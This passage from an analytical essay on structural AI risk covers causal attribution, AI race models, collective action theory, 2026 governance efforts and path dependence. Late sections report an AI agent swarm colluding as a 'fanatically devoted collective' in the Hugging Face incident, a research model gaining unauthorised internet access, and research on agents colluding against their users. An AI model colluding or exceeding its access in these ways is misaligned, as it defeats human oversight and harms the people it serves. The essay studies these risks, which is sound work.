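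People could later explain such a catastrophe by the actions of many companies and AI systems, none of them mainly to blame, or by the competitive pressure that drove them. Critch accepts both explanations, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. The first suggests giving every AI system a strong preference against harming humanity, and the second suggests reducing the pressure to compete. He thinks people probably need both remedies. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised him on the concept, explains such catastrophes through the structure of markets. Whether an industry has monopolies, unions or captured regulators may explain a failure better than any particular firm's actions.

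Critch wrote every version of the story to reach the same ending, so the versions illustrate a robust process but aren't evidence that competition over AI is one. The different outcomes for Waymo, Cruise and Uber suggest that who takes part can matter, at least for a while. Critch himself mentions research on industries where competition raised safety standards.

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, keeps both directions of influence between AI and society and adds a class for feedback loops, in which each side's response makes the original problem worse. In his example, American distrust of China led to restrictions on advanced chips, which created a black market and sped up China's efforts to make its own. Kilian concedes that his scheme has a chicken-and-egg problem, and two of his classifications show it. He lists social media algorithms under causes that start with AI systems,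 although companies had commercial reasons to build them. AI's gradual narrowing of human choices goes under causes that start with society, because businesses have incentives to adopt AI, even though the narrowing comes from what the systems recommend.

### Why the shares exceed 100 per cent

Some invented numbers show why it can be impossible to separate the causes. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe over some period depends only on whether a society has advanced AI and whether it coordinates well:

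| | Good coordination | Poor coordination |
|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 0% | 1% |
| Advanced AI | 2% | 20% |

As an illustration with invented numbers, the risk in a society with both advanced AI and poor coordination might be 20 per cent. Removing AI would lower it to 1 per cent, a cut of 95 per cent. Keeping AI but fixing coordination would lower it to 2 per cent, a cut of 90 per cent. If each cut is taken as that factor's share of the risk, the shares add up to 185 per cent, because they overlap.

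The arithmetic is correct. If the two risks added up, the total would be 3 per cent. The other 17 percentage points exist only when AI and poor coordination occur together, so removing either one removes all 17, and the calculation counts them twice. A single split could assign half of the 17 points to each cause. AI would then account for 10.5 of the 20 points and poor coordination for 9.5, but the even split would be an accounting convention rather than an empirical finding.

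The order in which the causes appeared can also mislead. Poor coordination is much older than AI, so AI appears to have raised the risk from 1 per cent to 20. If a society already had AI and then lost its ability to cooperate, the same numbers would make the loss of cooperation appear to have raised it. The origin test therefore shows which cause came first, not which matters more.

Epidemiologists have a well-developed account of such cases. Kenneth Rothman proposed in 1976 that a disease occurs when a set of component causes is complete, and that no component has to be enough by itself. *Educational note*, an introduction to types of causes, illustrates this with heart attacks. In a younger woman, the set may include smoking and oral contraceptives, while an older man may have a heart attack through a different set that includes neither.

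*On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) describes a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, some of whom smoke, work with asbestos or do both. Of the 35 who fall ill, 21 would have stayed well if either exposure had been removed. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases, or 86 per cent, and removing asbestos would prevent 25, or 71 per cent. The two shares add up to more than 100 per cent because both include the same 21 people. In *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (2006), the public health researcher Beverly Levine writes that this usually happens when shares are calculated one cause at a time. She agrees with the statistician Oscar Kempthorne that it is meaningless to divide an outcome among causes that act together.

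Rothman and Greenland (2005) point out in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* that the strength of a cause also depends on how common the other causes it acts with are. In the invented example, AI adds 19 percentage points of risk where coordination is poor but only 2 where it is good. It is therefore impossible to say how dangerous AI is without specifying the society that will use it.

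The table also shows where this view differs from the view that AI is purely an amplifier. If AI only enlarged existing coordination problems, it would add no risk where coordination was good, and the 2 per cent would be zero. Anyone who thinks AI systems might escape human control even in a careful and cooperative world believes this number is above zero.

The table treats AI and poor coordination as separate factors, but feedback loops of the kind Kilian describes connect them. Suppose coordination has a 60 per cent chance of failing without AI and an 80 per cent chance with it, because AI makes treaties harder to verify. The risk with AI is then 16.4 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent if AI had no effect on coordination. The difference of 3.6 points is both an effect of AI and a failure of coordination, and further measurement would not settle which to call it.

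People can still compare remedies. Suzuki (2025), in *Unraveling Causality*, distinguishes causal models used to answer "why does it happen?" from those used to answer "what if?", and policymakers mostly need answers to the second question. In the society with a 20 per cent risk, a treaty with an even chance of fixing coordination would lower the risk to 11 per cent, while a ban with a one in ten chance of preventing advanced AI would lower it only to 18.1 per cent. The treaty would help far more, even though AI had the larger share of the blame.

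The effect of removing a problem also depends on how it is removed. Levine observes that reducing obesity through better eating would affect deaths very differently from reducing it through liposuction, so removing obesity has no single effect on deaths. Similarly, a negotiated pause and a war that destroyed chip factories would both leave the world with less AI, but the war would also wreck coordination. The remedy test therefore suits the structural view better than the test of origin, provided that whoever applies it specifies the remedy.

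### Direct risks and risk factors

Toby Ord's distinction between existential risks and risk factors, from *The Precipice*, is another way to describe causes that act through one another. An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, while a risk factor makes such a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to it. The usual example of a risk factor is a war between great powers, which might not end civilisation directly but could push governments to use nuclear weapons or develop something worse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) takes up this distinction.

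Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI can be a risk factor even if nobody ever builds AGI. Recommendation algorithms that spread falsehoods could make people less willing to follow health advice during a pandemic more dangerous than Covid-19. An arms race over AI could raise the chance of nuclear war and draw money and attention away from other dangers. It could also encourage developers to cut corners on safety, which would matter most if they were close to building AGI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expect AI to have little effect on the risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes, beyond a general loss of attention and ability to respond.

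They present this as a hypothesis and don't estimate how strong any of the links are. They also mostly leave out how AI could help people deal with the same dangers. Their map is useful for finding ways AI could lead to catastrophe, but it doesn't show that today's AI has raised the total risk.

A coordination failure is usually a risk factor rather than a direct risk, because it rarely destroys anything by itself. In the invented table, poor coordination directly causes only a 1 per cent risk but raises the risk from AI tenfold, so a ranking of direct risks would badly understate its importance. Permanent lock-in of terrible values, however, could itself be the catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen note that a stable Orwellian regime would meet Ord's definition, and they treat AI surveillance as one factor that makes such a regime more likely.

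### How taxonomies file these problems

Some lists of AI risks separate the two problems in much the same way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, the last of which arise as AI becomes part of larger social systems. It puts value lock-in under systemic risks, along with power concentration and mass unemployment. It lists coordination failures separately as "risk amplifiers", along with accidents and corporate indifference. Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as amplifying old problems, whereas here an old problem amplifies the risks of AI. Both can be true, as in Kilian's feedback loops.

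Coordination failures are hard to place in other schemes because those schemes classify risks by who did what. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the cause is intentional, and whether it comes before or after deployment. The repository classifies 1,480 of 1,725 potential risks this way. It leaves some out because their descriptions are too broad, including "damage to political and economic institutions", which many people who write about structural risk fear. A race is hard to classify even when the description is precise, because each company intends to release its product but perhaps none of them intends the race.

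The database also groups risks into domains. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) objects that some of these domains, such as the failures and limitations of AI systems, are causes of harm rather than kinds of harm. It proposes separate lists for harms and their sources. An analyst could then record competition between companies as a source and lock-in as a harm, without having to choose one heading for both. Other schemes make AI races a main category, alongside malicious use, failures within organisations and rogue AI.

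Collections of incidents have a different limitation, because they record only specific events. Competition that makes every company slightly less careful might contribute to a hundred incidents without appearing in the description of any of them. *RiskNet* (2026), one such collection, is built from news reports. It uses the MIT domains and causal features and adds the four risk levels of the European Union's AI Act, from minimal to unacceptable. These levels grade how serious a risk is and don't identify its cause.

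Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists structural risks separately from misuse, misalignment and mistakes. These are harms from interactions among people, organisations or AI systems that changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented. The paper calls this category much bigger than the others and harder for a developer to address, because the remedies often require new norms or institutions. It therefore concentrates on misuse and misalignment, although it expects some of the same technical work to help with structural risks. That is a sensible limit for an engineering plan, but Google DeepMind is also one of the companies competing to develop advanced AI, so it contributes to some of the risks that it is poorly placed to solve alone.

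### Vague borders and missing culprits

Structural risk may be too broad a category to explain much. Clarke and Whittlestone admit that its boundaries would be vague, and Kilian writes that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. Levine discusses a similar problem with disease, where counting "being over 15" as a risk factor for breast cancer could account for 100 per cent of cases and still reveal nothing about the cause. Incentives affect nearly everything that people do at work, so a broad enough definition would make nearly every AI risk structural without explaining what causes it.

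In the comments on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, one of its two authors later came to a similar conclusion. The author wrote that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often a mixture of all three. The author advised people to keep these causes in mind, but thought that sorting risks by whichever was "mostly" responsible added confusion.

The structural view is stronger when it specifies a particular pressure and a change that would relieve it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on systems safety engineering, which distinguishes an accident from a hazard, meaning a condition that could lead to one. The best defence is to design the hazard out of the system. Uber's disabled brake was a hazard, and so was a management that rewarded engineers for a smooth ride. An inspector could have found both before the crash, but could not check for something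 as general as "competition makes AI dangerous".

A structural explanation can also make it seem that nobody is responsible. The AI researcher David Krueger was worried about responsibility when he argued for the term "structural". Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected to the two older labels for existential risks, or "x-risks". He thinks "accident" excuses the developers by suggesting that nobody could have foreseen the disaster, while "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted it to happen. He expects most of the danger to come from people who don't want a disaster but will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. He calls most of this risk structural and compares it to climate change.

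Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that "accident" and "structural" had the opposite connotations for him. He noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas to him "structural" sounds as if no person or organisation did anything wrong. Krueger thought this was a good point but still considered "structural" the better description in many cases. He feared that without the term, people would think developers only needed to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that discourage care.

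Another researcher, Steven Byrnes, defended the word "accident". He argued that it doesn't rule out blame, since the official inquiry into the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station assigned plenty. He also wanted a simple way to describe AI doing something its makers never intended, because newcomers often assume that any AI catastrophe must be somebody's plan. Much of the exchange was about what the words suggest to different people. But Krueger also thought that people who talk about accidents can take it for granted that someone will build the dangerous system, when with good coordination, people could decide not to.

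*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues from three past technological disasters that AI organisations may drift towards failure without negligence or malice, even while they complete every safety procedure. If this is right, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible, because an investigator might find that everyone had followed the rules. But as Krueger put it in the same discussion, "a known side-effect is not an accident." Once managers know that organisations like theirs tend to drift, doing nothing about it starts to look like negligence.

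A comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's post lists five grades of responsibility that the law already distinguishes: intent, a known side effect, recklessness, negligence and accident. Uber's engineers did not want anyone to die, but they switched off a brake on purpose. Fear for their jobs explains that decision but doesn't make it an accident. Pressure on the leaders of AI companies likewise explains their decisions without making them accidents. Amodei may have been right at Davos about the pressure from geopolitical adversaries, but Anthropic's later delay showed that the company had some room to choose.

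## Whether collective action theory already covers the AI race

Since the 1960s, social scientists have studied why people who share an interest fail to act on it. Anthropic's six-week delay was an exception to this pattern. If the explanations from that research fit the AI companies, the race is largely an old problem, and governments should start with the remedies that have worked elsewhere.

### When groups cooperate

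The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a shared interest is not enough to make a group act, because each member pays the full cost of its contribution but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a safety method costs 30 to develop and is worth 120 in total to the companies that share it. With three equal companies, each gets 40 in benefit, so any one of them would profit from developing it alone. With six, each gets only 20, so none would. If one of the six is big enough to get 60, it will develop the method and the others will benefit for free. Olson concluded that large groups usually need either coercion or "selective incentives", which are private rewards for contributors only, such as the insurance a trade union offers its members.

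By this standard the leading AI companies are a small group, which should make cooperation easier. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. If the programmes behind the leaders can catch up, the group that has to cooperate is much larger.

Another economist, Thomas Schelling, studied rules that people would vote for but would not follow alone. His example in a 1973 article was ice hockey players, few of whom wore helmets. A player who wore one saw a little less and looked timid, but if the league required helmets, no player would be at a disadvantage. Schelling also asked how many people have to join before restraint benefits those who join, even if everyone else carries on. American AI companies face that question when they consider a pact that leaves out Chinese companies.

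The political scientist Elinor Ostrom looked for groups that had solved collective action problems. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes fisheries, forests and pastures that their users had managed for generations. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each villager send only as many cows to the shared alpine pasture as he could feed through the winter. Compliance was easy to check because anyone could count the cows. Ostrom drew eight design principles from such cases, and *From Firms to Computation* (2025) applies them to AI. The principles include clear boundaries around who may use the resource, a say for users in changing the rules, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that fit the seriousness of the offence.

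Repeated dealings can help sustain cooperation too. In the prisoner's dilemma, two companies get 3 each per round if both slow down and 2 each if neither does, while a lone defector gets 4. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *p*, and each company slows down until the other defects, then never slows down again. Slowing down earns 3 a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*). Defecting earns 4 once and 2 a round afterwards, for an expected total of 4 + 2*p*/(1 − *p*). Slowing down is at least as good whenever *p* is one half or more. If a defector can stay hidden for one extra round, it gets 4 twice, and *p* has to be at least 0.71. Cooperation therefore depends on companies expecting to deal with each other for long enough and detecting defection quickly, and both conditions may be lacking in AI.

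### How much of this has reached writing on AI

*Collective action on artificial intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) reviews earlier work on AI and collective action and finds it "generally poorly grounded in the broader social science study" of collective action. The paper surveys three kinds of remedy (government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by communities) and recommends drawing on all of them.

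The mathematical work on AI races has improved a good deal since then. Drew Fudenberg, who helped develop the theory of repeated games in the 1980s, published two papers on AI races with Andrew Koh in 2026. That year, the economist Li Gan built another model, based on earlier work about companies racing for patents.

Ostrom's influence is growing too, but mostly in work on problems other than the AI race. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites researchers who apply Ostrom's principles to shared data, and extends the idea to computing power. A pact to slow down is different because companies would have to refrain from something rather than share a resource. Ostrom also studied institutions that had lasted for decades or centuries, and no pact between AI companies is old enough to study that way. De Neufville and Baum's criticism is therefore out of date for game theory but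 still largely fair for the study of real institutions.

### A race model with no AI in it

The best-known model of an AI race is older than their review. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

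Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, so its AI would succeed with a probability of about *s* − *d*. If it concedes, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. The second team does better by undercutting the leader when *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), that is, when *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore stay in front with a safety level of *d*/*e*, or with full precautions if *d*/*e* is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues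 give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40 per cent. A leader who took full precautions at that lower enmity would lose the race, because the second team would get almost 0.7 by undercutting the leader on safety and 0.5 by conceding. Once enmity falls to 0.3, the leader can take full precautions without losing the race.

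The derivation doesn't refer to AI, and Armstrong and colleagues say that the model applies to other technology races. It requires a large prize for the first team and a way to go faster by taking fewer precautions. It also assumes that a disaster leaves everyone with nothing, which narrows the range of technologies it fits. A drug that poisons patients may ruin its maker, but it leaves competitors in business. A race to engineer viruses would fit much better, since an escaped virus could reach everyone. Competitive pressure of this kind therefore fails the mechanism test as well as the origin test, even if AI turns out to be its most dangerous case.

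In the model, surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can also make disaster more likely. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 0.5. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, the average chance rises to 83 per cent, because teams that learn they are close in capability cut their precautions further.

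The case for openness is stronger in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), because the companies it models can react to one another over time. Two companies choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. Getting ahead of safety exposes both to a disaster that would end their profits. They race if the danger is low and hold back out of self-interest if it is high. In between, either outcome can sustain itself. Restraint becomes harder when companies can hide their newest systems until release, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other responds.

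*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that cannot start again once they stop, each fearing that the other may be the reckless kind that never stops. If that fear is strong enough, both race until disaster strikes. Detecting a rival's stop faster can do harm at middling levels of trust, since a company may wait for its rival to stop first. The effect of transparency therefore depends on what the companies would learn. News that a rival is close behind may speed up a race, while prompt proof that a rival has stopped may help to end one.

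People's behaviour in a laboratory partly fits these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of players chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, for at least five rounds. Unsafe moves brought a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no difference. However, in an analysis of 338 players, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one, and players who had fallen behind took more risks. This is at best suggestive evidence about AI companies, because the researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and the risk fell on the individual player instead of on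 everyone.

### What might set AI apart

Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly often hold back because each can punish the other later for cheating. If the first country to build superintelligence wins for good, the others lose that chance. President Trump seems to see the race this way. "You're going to have a winner and a loser," he said at the White House in September 2026, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. People have expected a decisive advantage before and been wrong, or at least early. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and its rivalry with the Soviet Union went on for another four decades. But the belief that the winner will win for good can drive a race whether or not it is true.

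Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much the contest to arrive first adds to the risk of catastrophe. The model follows three companies from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule on how much computing each may spend on making AI more capable. Each company gains from arriving first but counts only its own share of the danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, removing the contest for the prize before correcting for the uncounted danger closes over 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the chance is 25 per cent, it closes 69 per cent.

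These inputs are illustrative, and several come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Racing companies in the model use half their computing power for capability research. By the paper's formula, a common rule that stretched the transition to 69 months would have to cut that share to about 0.06 per cent, which is close to a pause. Milder restraint adds little time because computing power keeps growing. Cutting the share to 25 per cent adds only about four months.

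The speed of AI progress creates another difficulty because governments act slowly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The first SALT talks on nuclear missiles took two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972. Gan's companies would finish their race in about a year and a half, covering the second half of the distance in about three months.

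Weapons technology also advanced faster than the SALT negotiations. During the talks, the United States began fitting several warheads to a single missile, and the resulting agreement limited launchers but not warheads. The two sides still had years to negotiate another treaty, but AI progress may become too fast for that. If it does, AI passes the size test here.

Verification is a third difficulty, since data centres look alike from outside. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had a similar problem, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look like one that makes weapons. The treaty included no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. A thief can also copy a finished AI model in hours and run it elsewhere, which complicates verification further.

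One better precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union and the United States destroyed 2,692 missiles and stationed inspectors at the gates of each other's missile factories for 13 years. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators employee-like access to AI companies is similar, although he compared them to bank supervisors. In spring 2023, three of OpenAI's founders proposed a superintelligence agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The IAEA can track uranium and plutonium because they are scarce and difficult to produce. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent, but inspectors would also need to find out what the chips were computing. AI therefore passes the remedy test, because inspectors would need tools that no earlier treaty has required.

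Environmental agreements, another useful comparison, have had mixed results. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011. The Paris Agreement of 2015 attracted nearly every country by letting each choose its own target. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out gases that destroy the ozone layer, did much better. A few companies made most of the gases and were developing substitutes, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

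As in the ozone case, AI has few leading producers, and they rely on even fewer suppliers of advanced chips. A government that controls the chips could punish those outside an agreement, much as the Montreal Protocol did. But AI companies have no substitute to sell if they give up a more capable model, while chemical companies had replacements for the old gases. A climate treaty can also survive a few cheats, since their emissions only add to the total, but a single company losing control of a powerful AI might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

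### The attempts of 2026

The employees' letter of July 2026 reads almost like an application of Olson and Schelling. Its signatories wanted a rule because none of their employers would slow down alone. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) names Amodei among them. The signatories asked the US government to help build tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The letter shows that many insiders see the race as a collective action problem, but it is little evidence of whether they could solve that problem, because it committed nobody to slowing down.

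Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Each pause followed a failure in OpenAI's own systems, so the company had reason to stop regardless of what its competitors did. The pauses are evidence that a leading company can tolerate a delay of some days, but only weak evidence that rivals can agree to pause.

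Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September. It calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the rest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

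By Ostrom's standards the accord is a start, because the companies will meet regularly to set standards and an outsider will check on each of them. But it has no penalties and does not cover everyone who might compete. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among those who attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Gan adds that the accord does not limit speed, so each company still gains as much as before by going faster. In Gan's model, even requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing to safety would lower the risk only from 75 per cent to about 54 per cent, whereas the common rule on research would lower it to 4 per cent.

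Amodei's proposal of 30 November does address speed. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. Governments could block the training or use of models that posed unacceptable risks, and companies would have to assess those risks before training began. For now, Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait on its own, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Collective action theory would predict this difference in length, since a company can accept a longer delay if its rivals have to accept it too.

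Amodei also relies on something like Olson's selective incentives. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top, but admits that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into both the safety race and the race to advance AI, and that even the highest safety standard in the first race is far too low.

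### The charge of regulatory capture

Other critics doubt the motive. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column, calls the November plan regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. It claims that the outside evaluators would come from organisations with close financial and personal ties to Anthropic. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, had raised the same suspicion in September. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, since their two companies were the frontier, and to stop pretending they needed to form a cartel.

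Collective action theory partly supports the critics. Olson argued that a few companies with a lot at stake organise far more easily than millions of customers who each lose a little, so an industry often gets the rules it wants. A pact to slow AI development has the same structure as a pact to keep prices high, because each member gains by breaking it. Outsiders cannot easily tell the two apart. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

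Some details of the plan weaken the charge. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so small ones would be exempt. A waiting period hurts the leader most, because its followers can use the time to catch up. Amodei also wants to keep existing liability law and let states pass stricter rules in many areas. The choice of evaluators is a more serious concern, which a government could address by selecting and paying them itself. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports the opposite criticism from safety experts, who think the plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence outright.

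Sacks advises going ahead, but in Gan's model one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. The two leading companies would achieve more by slowing down together, but Amodei says that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. The US and Chinese governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The US and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first treaty limiting missiles in 1972.

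Britain hopes to bring in more countries when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that it would seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes China and the United States, the countries that matter most. But the four subjects do not include a limit on the speed of AI development, and countries find general principles the easiest part of an agreement to sign.

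### When the parties are AI systems

Olson, Schelling and Ostrom wrote about people and the organisations they run. AI agents now trade, write code and negotiate on behalf of their users, so they may face one another in the same collective action dilemmas. Whether they cooperate depends partly on how developers trained them.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) gave groups of five AI agents a shared lake to fish. The lake held up to 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left in it doubled each month, up to that limit. The group could take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely, or 10 per agent, but any agent could take more. Of the 15 language models tested, all but the most powerful failed to sustain the lake and similar shared resources, and even the best succeeded in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Agents that could talk to one another did better, as Ostrom would have expected.

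*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether cooperation spreads. Agents could give resources to a partner, who received twice the amount given. The richest half of each generation survived, and newcomers could learn from the survivors' strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended up with the most resources, followed by groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. When agents could also give up resources to punish one another, only the Claude groups used this to do even better.

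More reasoning does not always make models more cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave models 100 points to keep or put into a pool that was doubled and split equally among all players. A model without extended reasoning shared its points 96 per cent of the time, while a reasoning model shared them only 20 per cent of the time. The reasoning model may have reached the same conclusion as Olson, that an individual does better by letting others contribute.

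Developers have since replaced all these models, and games with a few simple rules are a poor guide to agents that handle real money. But models from the same period behaved very differently in the same game, and that finding will probably last. Unlike a fishing village, which has to work with the people it has, a developer can change how its agents behave before they interact.

Cooperation between AI agents can also be a problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes three ways groups of AI systems can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may collude against the people they are supposed to serve. The report also lists seven factors that make these failures more likely, including hidden information, an inability to make credible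 promises, and selection pressures that favour undesirable behaviour.

The Hugging Face incident looks like collusion. Amodei describes a swarm that behaved as a "fanatically devoted collective", whose members sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Olson's theory assumes that individuals would prefer to let others make the sacrifice. Copies of one model trained to reach one goal may have no such preference, so the free riding that has limited conspiracies among people might not limit them. A group with thousands of members and no free riders has few precedents, unlike the old failure that agents repeat when they fish a lake empty. This is therefore the best case for saying that AI passes the mechanism test.

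### AI as a help to cooperation

AI might also make agreements easier to reach and keep. Bargaining takes time, and people often misjudge what the other side would accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) had a language model draft statements for small British groups that disagreed about public policy. Participants preferred its drafts to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The participants had no wealth or military power at stake, so the result may not carry over to governments in an AI race.

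The stronger evidence concerns monitoring. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo and colleagues (2024) used AI to search satellite images for ships and found that about three quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels do not appear in public tracking systems. No coastguard could have examined all those images by hand. In the repeated dilemma above, cooperation needed at least a 0.71 chance of another round, but catching a cheat one round sooner lowered that minimum to 0.5. Better detection could therefore sustain agreements that would otherwise fail.

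AI might also ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy. An AI inspector could read a company's training records, report only whether the company had broken the rules, and then be deleted along with everything it had learned. A human inspector would remember any trade secrets in the records. But each side would have to trust that the AI inspector had no hidden loyalty to the other, and checking an AI system for hidden loyalties is an unsolved problem. Enforcement would also still depend on politics, because even a perfect record of violations deters nobody if no government will act on it.

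The same tools would help companies fix prices as well as cooperate on safety. Companies that use software to monitor every competitor's prices can detect and punish a discount within minutes, which makes an illegal cartel easier to maintain. The tools also have to be ready in time, because if a government waits for AI that can verify a slowdown, the same AI may already be able to build its successor.

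## Whether theories of path dependence already cover lock-in with today's AI

Waiting can also make a bad choice harder to undo, because people build skills, habits and equipment around whatever they already use. Economists and political scientists developed theories of this process, called path dependence, long before today's AI existed. If those theories explain how people come to depend on today's AI, and how it might narrow what they believe, then this kind of lock-in is another case of path dependence.

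### How a small lead can decide a market

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur imagined two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an outdated one. People's old machines wear out at different times. Each person then picks the technology worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone gains from picking a popular technology, because technologies improve as more people use them.

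Suppose people choose between two technologies, A and B. Each person values their favourite 10 units more than the other, and each earlier adopter adds 1 unit to a technology's value. If A is 4 adopters ahead, someone who prefers B still picks B, because A's lead is worth only 4 units. If A is 11 ahead, the same person picks A, and so does everyone who comes later.

Until one technology is 11 ahead, the lead changes by one with each choice, depending only on which kind of person comes next. An observer who doesn't know the order can predict that everyone will eventually choose the same technology, but not which one. With these numbers, each has an even chance, and it takes 121 choices on average for one to get 11 ahead. The result then becomes steadily harder to change. When A is 11 ahead, a subsidy of just over 1 unit would win back the people who prefer B. After another 100 adoptions, it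 would take more than 101 units.

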